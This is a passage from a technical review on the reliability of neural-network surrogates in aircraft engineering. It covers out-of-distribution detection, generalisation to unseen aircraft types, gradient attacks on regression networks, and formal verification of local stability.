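*SmOOD*, which Ben Braiek and colleagues published in the same year as the flight-test experiment, uses the error-based definition. Its three surrogates predict maximum take-off weight, time to climb and balanced field length. Balanced field length is the shortest runway on which the aircraft can either stop or complete its take-off after an engine fails at the critical speed. The 15 inputs describe the wing, the fuselage, the engine thrust and the masses of aircraft parts. The team had 2,259 designs for training and 1,960 for testing.

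They built the detector as follows:

1. They trained each network and measured its errors on validation data.
2. They estimated a 99% confidence interval for the error and labelled a design OOD if its own error exceeded the margin. The upper ends of the intervals were 5.2% of the output range for take-off weight, 8.7% for time to climb and 6.4% for field length.
3. They calculated four statistics of how sensitive the network is around each validation design.
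4. They trained a classifier to predict the OOD label from those four numbers.

The idea behind step 3 is that the simulation mostly responds smoothly to small design changes, so a network that responds erratically around some design has probably learned that region badly. The program adds small random noise $\Delta x$ to the inputs many times and computes

$$\text{SA}=\text{mean of }|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)|,\qquad \text{SV}=\text{variance of }|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)|$$

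$$\text{JA}=\|\text{mean of }J(x+\Delta x)\|,\qquad \text{JV}=\|\text{variance of }J(x+\Delta x)\|$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, which for one output is the vector of the network's slopes with respect to each input. The bars denote the magnitude of that vector.

If the predicted take-off weight changes by 30, 40 and 50 kg for three noisy copies of a design, SA is 40 kg and the changes have a standard deviation of about 8 kg. If the changes around another design are 20, 60 and 400 kg, SA is 160 kg and the standard deviation is about 170 kg. The erratic response makes the second prediction more suspect, even before anyone has calculated the true weight.

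The slopes need averaging because these networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, where the slope jumps. The variance is also needed because slopes of opposite sign can cancel in the mean. If half the noisy copies have slopes of 3 and 4 with respect to two input variables and the other half have −3 and −4, the mean slopes are zero and JA suggests a flat region, but JV is about 18, which reveals the kink.

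All four statistics relate to local robustness, but they describe typical behaviour under noise rather than the worst case. A narrow spike that the random copies miss would not affect them.

The classifier in step 4 uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It had few bad predictions to learn from. If every training design served once as a validation point, there were about 36 OOD examples for take-off weight and 32 for field length. The team therefore added synthetic examples of the rare class. The classifier gives each new design a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.5, engineers use the network's prediction. Otherwise, the program sends the design to the high-fidelity model.

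### What the detector found

The paper reports percentages and run times, from which one can work out most of the counts in this table.

| | Take-off weight | Time to climb | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD designs among 1,960 | 23 | 103 | 22 |
| OOD designs flagged (recall) | 21 (91%) | 96 (93%) | 16 (73%) |
| All designs flagged | 29 | 138 | 21 |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 72% | 70% | 76% |
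| Normalised RMSE, network alone | 3.19% | 8.03% | 3.61% |
| Normalised RMSE with fallback | 1.69% | 4.41% | 3.17% |
| Reduction in RMSE | 47% | 45% | 12% |
| Speed-up over simulation alone | 68 | 14 | 94 |

Engineers could halve the error in take-off weight by rerunning 1.5% of the designs. This is useful in early design work, where eight false alarms add less than a minute of computing.

The recall figures for take-off weight and field length rest on fewer than 25 cases each. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases, with $z=1.96$:

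$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval for field length, based on 16 out of 22 cases, is 52% to 87%, and the interval for take-off weight is 73% to 98%. These intervals overlap, so the data do not establish that the detector works better for one than for the other. Only time to climb, with 103 cases, has a reasonably precise estimate, between 87% and 97%.

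For field length, the detector caught almost three-quarters of the bad predictions, but the RMSE fell by only 12%. Because the RMSE squares each error, this means that 23% of the total squared error was removed, compared with 72% for take-off weight. The 99% confidence interval for the field-length test error is very wide for 1,960 designs (1.2% to 6.0%), which suggests that a few designs account for most of the squared error. The six bad predictions that the detector missed therefore probably include some of the worst, which recall does not show because it counts every bad prediction equally.

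The reported average speed-up of 58 may also be too high for an engineer who needs all three quantities. (The paper's table gives 14 for field length, but the run time and the average both imply 94.) All three quantities have exactly the same simulation time, which suggests that one run produces all of them. The engineer would then have to simulate every design that any detector flagged. That would be 138 to 188 designs, for an overall speed-up of 10 to 14.

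### Why Gaussian-process uncertainty did not help

Many aircraft engineers use a Gaussian process instead of a neural network as a surrogate. It predicts each output from similar training designs and supplies a standard deviation, which is meant to be large where the prediction is doubtful. Ben Braiek and colleagues trained one for each quantity, and each had a higher error than the neural network. For time to climb, the error was more than twice as high, and 41% of the Gaussian process's test predictions counted as out-of-distribution (OOD).

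The model's standard deviations did not help identify its bad predictions. They hardly differed between good and bad predictions, and the median was slightly lower for the bad ones. Bombardier's engineers said they had seen such overconfidence before, when an optimiser used the variance to choose promising designs.

The formula for the variance helps to explain this result:

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma_n^2I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

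The kernel $k$ measures how similar two designs are, $X$ contains the training designs, $K$ holds their similarities to each other, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise level. The training outputs do not appear in the formula and affect the variance only through the kernel's settings, which apply to the whole design space. If the training designs are spread evenly, the variance is similar almost everywhere, even if the true output changes gradually in one region and abruptly in another. The variance measures distance from the training data, and the experiment tested whether it predicts error.

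The experiment therefore shows that the variance fails to identify bad predictions within the sampled space, but not that it would fail to flag a design far outside that space. The comparison was also uneven, because the classifier was trained on labelled errors, while the standard deviation was calculated without them. The team did not try other uncertainty estimates on the same neural network, which would have shown whether the sensitivity statistics were responsible for the improvement.

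The team also tested a baseline rule of thumb that decides whether to send a Gaussian-process prediction to the simulation based on how much it differs from the known outputs of neighbouring designs. The rule found at most about a tenth of the bad predictions. For time to climb, only 14% of the designs it flagged were outside the training distribution, so choosing designs at random would have done better.

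Newer results on Gaussian processes are mixed. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared methods on models of turbulent flow. Outside the training data, the Gaussian process made the most accurate predictions, but a deep ensemble gave better uncertainty estimates. A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty.

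*A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification* (Davis and Renganathan, 2026) reports good estimates from a Gaussian process even when it extrapolates. Between 94.2% and 95.8% of its predictive samples fell within the true 95% intervals. The method corrects plentiful output from a less computationally demanding aerodynamic model with sparse measurements, so it has physical information between and beyond the measured points that a Gaussian process trained on the measurements alone would lack.

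### What SmOOD did not test

Ben Braiek and colleagues report drawing both training and test data from one Latin hypercube design. The test designs were new, but they came from the same ranges of the same variables. The detector therefore learned to predict large errors within the sampled design space. The study did not train or test it on aspect ratios beyond the sampled range or on unusual types of aircraft, so the recall of 91% does not measure how well it detects large errors on such inputs.

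There is reason to expect worse results outside the training distribution. Far enough from the data in any direction, the output of a network of this kind becomes a straight line. Every noisy copy of a design there has the same slope, so JV falls to zero and the other three statistics depend only on that slope. Unless the slope is unusual, the classifier might rate the design as safer than many designs inside the training range.

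The detector could also miss errors inside the sampled space if the network is too smooth. In the time-to-climb data, one design can climb well while a similar one fails to take off. A network whose output changes gradually across this boundary would have low sensitivity and large errors on both sides.

An engineer could test for both problems fairly quickly. The simulation took about 5.4 seconds per design, so simulating 1,000 designs from outside the sampled ranges would take about an hour and a half. Reporting recall separately for designs near and far from the training points would also help.

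### A wing surrogate tested on extreme regions

Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, ran a test closer to the one missing from *SmOOD*. They simulated 150,000 combinations of glider wing shape, speed and angle of attack, and kept 12,000 extreme cases out of training, in six groups of 2,000. The groups included the highest aspect ratios, the corners of the shape variables, and extreme combinations of speed and angle of attack.

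The surrogate is an ensemble of five networks. Its average error was 2.2% of each output's standard deviation on ordinary test cases and 6.0% on extreme ones. Among the groups of extreme cases, the error ranged from 2.5% for those where a stability derivative is close to changing sign to 7.7% for the corners. An average error 2.7 times as large may still be acceptable for choosing a wing, but anyone relying on the ordinary test error would have underestimated it.

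Disagreement among the ensemble's members was a poor warning of error. On ordinary test cases, it correlated only weakly with the actual error, with coefficients between 0.07 and 0.30. When the researchers turned the disagreement directly into 95% intervals, all 14 outputs needed for optimisation fell within their intervals in only 17.5% of ordinary cases and 11.7% of extreme ones.

A technique called conformal prediction then widened the intervals using separate calibration data. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) examines the technique's guarantees when data are scarce. The widened intervals covered all 14 outputs in 94.7% of ordinary cases, almost exactly as intended, but in only 73.8% of extreme ones. Using wider intervals for inputs far from the training data raised coverage in the extreme cases to 91.1%, but made the intervals 55% wider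 on average.

The researchers also limited how far the optimiser could move from the data by rejecting any candidate whose average distance to the 20 nearest training points exceeded a fixed limit. This limit would have rejected 7,163 of the 12,000 extreme cases and accepted the other 40%. Some of the groups were extreme in their outputs, such as the load at the wing root, and a wing can have an extreme load without having an unusual shape.

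After the search, the researchers chose 20 wings and simulated each at three speeds. The surrogate's error was 2.3%, about the same as on the ordinary test cases, and the intervals covered all 14 outputs in 58 of the 60 runs. This is encouraging, because optimisers tend to find designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. However, the researchers did not run the same search without the distance limit, so the limit may not be the reason for these results. The reference simulation also ignores air viscosity, and these figures do not include errors from that simplification.

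### Aircraft types missing from the training data

Leaving whole aircraft types out of the training data is a stricter test. In *On the generalization properties of deep learning for aircraft fuel flow estimation*, Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025) trained a single network on 64 aircraft types to predict fuel flow and tested it on 37 others, with 1,000 recorded flights for each type. The network's inputs include flight conditions, such as speed and altitude, and characteristics of the aircraft and its engines, such as wing area and rated thrust, so in principle it can predict fuel flow for aircraft types absent from its training data.

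The average error was 0.54% on new flights by the 64 aircraft types in the training data and 9.22% on the 37 types absent from it, 17 times as much. Testing only on new flights by the known types would have missed this increase. The reference values came from BADA, EUROCONTROL's performance model, so the errors measure agreement with BADA, not with measured fuel use. Errors against real measurements would also include measurement noise and any errors in BADA.

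For comparison, the team used the common workaround of taking the fuel flow of the most similar known aircraft and correcting it for weight and number of engines. This gave an average error of 16.11%. The table shows some individual types.

| Unseen type | Most similar training type | Distance | Error, network | Error, corrected substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-500 | Boeing 737-300 | 0.07 | 1.4% | 1.7% |
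| ATR 42-400 | ATR 42-500 | 0.08 | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| Airbus A380-841 | Boeing 747-8F | 0.49 | 15.2% | 28.8% |
| Fokker 100-650 | Embraer 145XR | 0.64 | 6.4% | 37.3% |
| Airbus A340-213 | Airbus A330-321 | 0.71 | 21.4% | 14.4% |

The team calculated the distances from aircraft and engine characteristics. Across the 37 types, the correlation between distance and the network's error is about 0.64, so distance accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in error. Distance is useful for deciding which aircraft need more checking, but it would not have identified the ATR 42-400 as one of them. The A340 has four engines, and the only four-engined aircraft in the training data were Boeing 747s.

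The network also overfitted, which ordinary validation did not reveal. During training, its error on unseen aircraft types varied erratically while its validation error on known types looked healthy. The training set contained millions of data points but only 64 sets of aircraft characteristics, so the network could learn quirks of those 64 aircraft. Jarry and colleagues reduced this problem by adding about 1% random noise to the characteristics during training. A performance surrogate trained on thousands of variants of a single aircraft may have the same weakness if engineers apply it to a different aircraft.

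The 9.22% error is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team compared noise levels and output layers on the same 37 types used for the final result. Another table in the paper gives 10.34% for the same noise level, and the error without noise was 13.46%.

The statistical test in the paper also overstates the certainty of the network's advantage, because it treats 38 million data points as independent. The number of aircraft types is a more realistic sample size. The network beat the corrected substitute on 26 types, lost on 10 and tied on one. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because five of the types are variants of the MD-80 and so are not independent.

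Three of the same researchers, Jarry, Dalmau and Very (2026), have since tried a more physical approach in *Extending Aircraft Coverage of the Poll–Schumann Model Using Public Data*. They calculate most of an aircraft's parameters from published dimensions and engine data, and use regression only for one constant that sets the scale of propulsion efficiency. When they left out one aircraft family at a time, the average error in this constant was 3.91%.

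That figure concerns one parameter of the model rather than its fuel prediction, so it is not comparable with 9.22%. The researchers also compared predictions with measured fuel flow on 100 flights, and the average error in cruise was 4.50%, about the same as with published parameters. But all those flights were by the A320-214, which the published tables already cover. Measured fuel data from an aircraft family outside those tables would be a better test of transfer.

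### Falling back on the slow model

In *SmOOD*, falling back to the high-fidelity model is practical because it happens rarely. The speed-up is roughly one divided by the share of designs sent to that model. If an optimiser moved into a region where a detector flagged 60% of designs, as the distance limit did for the extreme glider cases, the speed-up would fall to about 1.7. Engineers would then do better to run new simulations in that region and retrain the surrogate, as Bombardier's engineers suggested after each optimisation cycle.

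*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) tested this kind of retraining on a surrogate for car drag. On a family of saloon cars missing from the training data, the average error was 14.9% and $R^2$ was −18.42, so the squared error was about 19 times that of predicting the average drag for every car. The program flagged the family as unfamiliar and triggered 150 new simulations, of which 120 were used for retraining. For the optimised shape, the retrained surrogate's drag prediction was within 2.3% of the simulated value, and the simulation confirmed a 7.4% drag reduction from the original car.

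Researchers are also trying to test models on inputs like those an optimiser will generate. *Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction* (2026) takes its out-of-distribution test set from wing sections collected during an aerodynamic optimisation. These shapes are more relevant to a design surrogate than a random sample, although the result depends on which optimiser produced them.

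When a surrogate predicts a whole flow field, a program can also check whether the predicted flow satisfies the equations of fluid motion. *NeuroForge* (2026) reports that the remaining imbalance in these equations was a reliable sign of error even at Reynolds numbers (which combine speed, size and viscosity) and angles of attack outside the training range. However, an added correction step increased the error in one velocity component in every regime tested. This check doesn't work for surrogates that output only a take-off weight or a runway length, so their developers need other warning signals.

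Some uses of a performance model have no fallback. An angle-of-attack network trained on flight tests may have no accurate simulation to replace it, and a new test flight would take too long. An onboard system needs its answer immediately, so it cannot wait for a slow simulation.

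## Small input perturbations: attacks and formal proofs

An onboard network cannot fall back on a slow simulation when an input is doubtful, so engineers have to determine before installation how small input errors affect its output. An attack searches the permitted range around a flight condition for an input that moves the output beyond the tolerance. A verifier tries to prove that the range contains no such input.

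### Following the gradient

The swarm search on the Bombardier networks used only their outputs. A gradient attack also uses the weights to calculate the slope of the output with respect to each input.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label. Regression has no comparable natural margin, as *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) points out, so an attack on a regressor searches for the input within the permitted distance that makes the output deviate most. The engineer then compares that deviation with the tolerance.

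Suppose a network predicts an angle of attack of 5.0 degrees at 150 knots and 60 tonnes, and the inputs may be wrong by 1 knot and 0.5 tonnes. An attack that tries to raise the prediction works like this:

1. It calculates the slopes at the starting point, say −0.1 degrees per knot and +0.12 degrees per tonne.
2. It moves each input by a quarter of its permitted error in the direction that raises the output, to 149.75 knots and 60.125 tonnes.
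3. It recalculates the slopes, which may have changed, and takes another step.
4. If a step takes an input outside its permitted range, the attack moves it back to the limit.
5. After a set number of steps, it reports the highest prediction it found.

A second attack looks for the lowest prediction. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The simpler fast gradient sign method (FGSM) goes to the limit in one step:

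$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is the quantity to increase and $\epsilon$ is the permitted change. If the slopes in the example stayed constant, both methods would find 5.16 degrees. If the slope became −1 degree per knot below 149.6 knots, both would find 5.7 degrees, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.5. FGSM checks only the end point, so it would miss a spike in the middle of the range.

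If $J$ is the squared difference from the original prediction, its gradient is zero at the unperturbed input, so the attack has no direction to follow. Running separate attacks to raise and lower the prediction avoids this. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) instead used the squared error against the true value. They assumed that the perturbation leaves the true value unchanged, which they acknowledge is not strictly correct.

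Engineers can also reuse attacks designed for classifiers. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a presentation on work at Airbus, treats "within the limits", "too low" and "too high" as three classes, so any attack that changes the class reveals a violation.

### Inputs in different units

A single value of $\epsilon$ makes sense only if the inputs have comparable scales. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a network to steer a simulated drone modelled on a winged seed. The drone's pitch angle varies over a range of 0.86 and its horizontal position over a range of about 41, so a change of 0.1 is 12% of the pitch range but only 0.2% of the position range. They therefore rescaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1 before attacking the network.

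Rescaling makes the ranges equal, but it does not make the perturbations realistic. A tenth of the spread in airspeed might be 3 knots, a plausible sensor error, while a tenth of the spread in altitude might be 1,000 feet, which would be a serious fault. Percentage perturbations depend on where the scale starts. A 5% change at 10 °C is half a degree if the temperature is in Celsius, but 14 degrees if it is in kelvin. Limits based on sensor accuracy avoid both problems, once the engineer converts them to the network's scale.

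### How far attacks move the predictions

Nguyen and Raff attacked networks on six prediction tasks, none of them from aviation. In the two closest to aviation, a network with one hidden layer estimates compressor or turbine wear in a simulated ship's gas turbine from 16 measurements. They allowed each normalised input to change by up to 0.1 and ran PGD for ten steps. The RMSE rose about sevenfold for the compressor, from 0.018 to 0.13, and almost tenfold for the turbine.

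These networks predicted poorly even without an attack. The compressor coefficient in this data set ranges only from 0.95 to 1, so always predicting the middle value would have given a smaller error than 0.018. The experiment shows that an attack can change a regressor's output by a large amount, but it is weak evidence about networks that fit their data well.

Nguyen and Raff also checked whether attacks work best where training points are sparse. They found no such pattern, and on the gas turbine data the largest deviations occurred only where points were dense. This agrees with the Bombardier experiment, in which violations were as common around training points as around held-out ones.

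Attacks on models of flight data are rare. Hashemi and Botez (2023), in *A Novel Flight Dynamics Modeling Using Robust Support Vector Regression*, attacked a model of a drone with a 4.2-metre wingspan. The model uses support vector regression, an older method than deep neural networks. It uses altitude, speed and mass to predict the coefficients that describe how the drone responds to its controls. An adversarial sample moved the predicted dynamics far from the correct ones, and the controller that relied on these predictions failed.

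Retraining on a mixture of ordinary and attacked samples prevented the failure. The controller's rise time for a change in pitch was then 5.29 seconds, compared with 4.87 seconds for the original model without an attack. Hashemi and Botez interpret the slower response as a loss of accuracy, although a controller's speed is only an indirect measure of its model's accuracy. The experiment shows that such a model can fail but does not measure how often it would.

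### Bounding the output

A verifier has to account for every point in the permitted range, so it calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The main difficulty is the ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero.

Consider a tiny network for angle of attack. Let $a$ be the number of knots by which the speed is below its measured value, and $b$ the number of tonnes by which the weight is above its measured value. Both lie between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons:

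$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a+b-1,\qquad z_i=\max(0,h_i)$$

$$\text{angle}=5+0.4z_1-0.4z_2$$

At the measured values, $a$ and $b$ are zero and the prediction is 5 degrees. The question is whether the prediction can change by more than 0.5 degrees.

The simplest method propagates intervals. Since $h_1$ lies between −2 and 2 and $h_2$ lies between −3 and 1, $z_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $z_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The angle must lie between 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 and 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 degrees. The upper bound exceeds 5.5, so the method cannot prove stability. The bound is too loose because the method combines the highest $z_1$ with the lowest $z_2$, even though both depend on the same $a+b$.

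A better method keeps track of that dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For the upper bound, it can use

$$z_1\le 0.5h_1+1,\qquad z_2\ge 0.5h_2$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels $a+b$ and leaves $z_1-z_2\le 1.5$, so the angle is at most 5.6 degrees. A similar pair of lines gives a lower bound of 4.8 degrees. CROWN, a widely used program, propagates such linear bounds through whole networks. Its successor, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds.

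The bound of 5.6 still exceeds 5.5, although this network is stable. Bound propagation is incomplete, meaning it can prove stability but not a violation. If its bounds are too wide, the result is unknown.

### Complete verifiers and their cost

A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. In the example, it checks each possible combination of neurons being on or off. If $a+b$ is negative, both are off and the angle is 5 degrees. If $a+b$ is between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the angle rises to at most 5.4 degrees. If $a+b$ is above 1, both are on, their changes cancel, and the angle stays at 5.4 degrees. The largest possible change is therefore 0.4 degrees, and the network is stable.

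Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses these cases as equations for an optimisation program. Each neuron whose input $h$ can lie anywhere between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$ gets a switch $d$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$z\ge 0,\quad z\ge h,\quad z\le u\,d,\quad z\le h-l(1-d)$$

These conditions force $z$ to be zero when $d=0$ and to equal $h$ when $d=1$. The engineer adds the condition that the angle is above 5.5 or below 4.5 and asks for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and proving that none exists proves stability. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search the same cases by logical reasoning. They assume that a neuron is on or off, check whether the remaining conditions can hold together, and backtrack if not.

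In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with every neuron that could be on or off. The angle-of-attack network in the Bombardier study has 224 hidden neurons, so it has up to $2^{224}$ combinations, or about $10^{67}$. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one. Over a small input range, most neurons also stay on or stay off. Over a wider range, more neurons can switch and the bounds loosen from layer to layer, so a proof that takes seconds for errors of 1 knot may never finish for errors of 20 knots.

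Performance models are easier to verify because they have few inputs. A verifier can halve the range of each input and bound the output over each resulting part separately. This produces 16 parts for four inputs, but $2^{216}$ for 216 inputs.

### The Airbus study of local stability

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, combined these methods on surrogate networks developed at Airbus to predict stress at different places in an aircraft's structure from the external loads. Airlines currently replace structural parts based on conservative assumptions about the whole fleet. A fast stress model could let them base maintenance on each aircraft's own history.

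Each network has 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 neurons and 81 outputs, with about 76,000 weights in total. The team allowed every load to vary independently by 5%. Predicted stresses of up to 10 in normalised units could change by at most 1, and larger ones by at most 5%. A test point counted as stable only if all 81 outputs stayed within these limits.

The team tested 1,000 points in three stages. They used PGD to search for violations, then CROWN to try to prove the remaining points stable, and finally a MILP solver on the points still undecided, with a limit of five minutes per point. The table gives the results for two networks that differ in the number of training epochs.

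| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified by PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Proved stable by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved stable by MILP | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for MILP alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The verifiers therefore gave a definite answer for every point on a single computer. For the longer-trained network, the last 23 points took 96% of the time. Running MILP on all 1,000 points revealed no unstable points that PGD had missed. PGD alone would have given the right answer for these networks, but only the proofs could confirm that. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need stronger attacks.

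About 45% of the points failed, but some of these failures may reflect correct physics rather than faulty predictions. Suppose two loads contribute +60 and −40 to a stress of 20. If the first grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the stress rises by 25%, to 25, so even a perfect model would fail the test. Such cancellations are likely with 216 loads that can push and pull on the same part.

The tolerance also drops abruptly, from 1 at a predicted stress of 10 to 0.55 at a stress of 11. This probably helps explain why the team found almost all counterexamples above 10. The team suggests investigating looser limits.

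Longer training did not make the networks more stable, which shows that a better fit does not guarantee stability. The proofs cover only the 1,000 regions around the test points, so the networks could still make unstable predictions for a flight whose loads fall between those regions.

### How close this is to a performance model

The stress network resembles a performance surrogate in most of the ways relevant to verification. It is a ReLU regressor that replaces a slow simulation, and it is larger than either Bombardier network. Verifying a typical performance network at individual flight points should therefore be feasible, especially since such a network has far fewer inputs. The open-source version of the Airbus program includes an example that estimates runway braking distance, a performance quantity.

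However, choosing the right tolerance is a different problem. Stress is often nearly proportional to load, while angle of attack depends on the square of speed and changes abruptly with flap setting. An engineer could use the physics to derive a separate tolerance for each flight point, allowing a larger change in slow flight than in fast flight. No known published work proves local stability for a network trained on flight-test performance data, so the Airbus run times are the best available estimate of how long such a proof would take.

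### Verification results from 2025 and 2026

Kessler and colleagues had more difficulty verifying a much smaller network, a drone controller with six inputs and 11 hidden neurons. They used Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to check stability around training points. When every normalised input could change by 0.001, Marabou proved 17% of the points stable at the strictest tolerance and 98.5% at the next strictest. When the inputs could change by 0.01, it ran out of time before checking 100 points at three of the four tolerances.

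The way they posed the problem probably contributed to the time-outs. Marabou could not evaluate the same network at two inputs, so they combined two copies into one network. The Airbus team needed only one copy because it calculated the original prediction beforehand and treated it as a constant.

Kessler and colleagues also tried to prove directional rules over the controller's whole range. One rule was that the network must pitch the drone down if the drone is far enough above its target path. The proof succeeded only when "far enough" meant 46 units for the ordinary network and 30 for one trained on attacks, while the horizontal position only reaches about 42. They concluded the guarantee was too weak to be useful.

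General-purpose verifiers are improving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven programs on 25 sets of problems, including one on the remaining useful life of aircraft components. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting the problem into cases, and runs on a graphics processor. Its developers report that a new technique cut the running time for one class of control problems by more than half.

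The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Verifiers can contain errors too, so tool qualification matters when a proof replaces other work.

The best-known proofs in aviation concern a classifier. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the SMT solver Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose networks choose between manoeuvre advisories. The paper reports that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size, which in practice limits the solver to bounded local regions. Newer programs are much faster, but they all still take exponential time in the worst case.

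For networks too large to verify, there is a statistical alternative. Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, add random noise to the inputs many times and count how often the output stays within its tolerance. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the share of acceptable outputs is at least $p$, then after any shift smaller than

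$$r=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big)$$

the share is still at least $P$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, if noise of 1 knot leaves 99% of the predictions acceptable, a shift of up to 1.04 knots leaves at least 90% acceptable. The method needs no access to the weights, but its guarantee applies to predictions made with added noise and allows some of them to be wrong. For a small performance network, a proof without these limitations is usually within reach. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested the method on locating cameras, not on flight data.

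### Training a network to be stable

An engineer who finds an unstable network can retrain it. The simplest approach is to add attacked inputs to the training data, but their correct outputs are unknown, as in the Bombardier retraining. Ducoffe describes one method that corrects only the predictions outside the tolerance. For example, with limits of 4.5 and 5.5 degrees, a prediction of 5.3 needs no correction, and a prediction of 5.7 gets a training target of 5.5.

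Nguyen and Raff take the permitted change from the data. For each training point $x_i$ with true value $y_i$, they find its nearest neighbour, $x_i'$ with true value $y_i'$, and add the penalty

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[(\Delta y)^2\ \text{ if }\ |\Delta y|>|y_i-y_i'|,\ \text{ otherwise } 0\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is a random input change and $\Delta y$ is the resulting change in the prediction. The size of $\Delta$ is limited to a multiple of the distance to the neighbour. Suppose the angles at a flight point and its neighbour are 6.0 and 6.3 degrees. A change of 0.2 degrees in the prediction costs nothing, while a change of 0.5 degrees adds 0.25 to the average.

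The table shows the mean squared errors for networks with and without this penalty.

| Prediction | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, PGD | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Number of murders | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of CT scan slice | 94.1 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
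| Compressor wear | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Turbine wear | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

The penalty reduced the error under attack in every case, though the improvement for turbine wear is well within the variation between training runs. On unperturbed inputs, the error rose by 54% for CT scans but fell by 86% for murders, presumably because the network trained without the penalty had overfitted. Greater stability therefore does not always reduce accuracy, particularly when the original network is badly fitted.

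The penalty is weakest where flight data are sparse, which is also where engineers have the fewest other checks. If the nearest test point is 30 knots away and its angle differs by 4 degrees, the network's prediction can change by up to 4 degrees without a penalty.

Lipschitz constraints limit the slope directly, so that the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant. A limit of 0.5 degrees per knot would guarantee the tolerance used above at every speed. But with weight and flap setting fixed, the angle of attack changes about six times as much per knot at 110 knots as at 200. A single limit that allows the correct response at 110 knots would also allow a false jump at 200, and a tighter limit would force errors at low speed.

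Kessler and colleagues instead penalised the steepest slope that PGD found around the training points. In the strictest test with input changes of 0.001, the share of points proved stable rose from 17% to 24%. They expected some loss of accuracy and cautioned that their two networks may not have been equally accurate to begin with.

Certified training uses bound propagation during training. In the two-neuron example, interval propagation gave an upper bound of 5.8 degrees. With a limit of 5.5, the training algorithm would penalise the excess of 0.3, even though the network never exceeds 5.4. Certified training therefore favours networks that are easy to verify as well as stable. Ducoffe reports that it reduced the success rate of attacks by 5 to 10% on single-output versions of the five most problematic stress outputs. This is a modest gain, given the extra calculation required at every training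 step.

### Whether worst-case perturbations matter without an attacker

One objection to all of this work is that nobody is attacking the aircraft. An attack sets every input to its most harmful value at once, while sensor errors are mostly unrelated to one another and partly cancel.

The objection is stronger for networks with more inputs. Suppose an output responds equally strongly to every input, and each input has an independent error spread evenly over its permitted range. With four inputs, as in the angle-of-attack network, random errors produce more than half of the worst-case change about 8% of the time. With 216 inputs, as in the stress network, a change of half the worst case is almost 13 standard deviations from the mean and will practically never occur. The loads on a wing also rise and fall together in a gust, so many of the load combinations considered in the Airbus attack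 may be physically impossible.

Ducoffe and colleagues defend the requirement on physical grounds. Stress varies continuously with load, so a model that gives very different stresses for nearly equal loads is wrong even if no attacker chose those loads. Nguyen and Raff regard successful attacks as a symptom of numerical instability, a fault that engineers would not accept in conventional software. An unstable network may give visibly different results after a harmless change, such as rounding its inputs.

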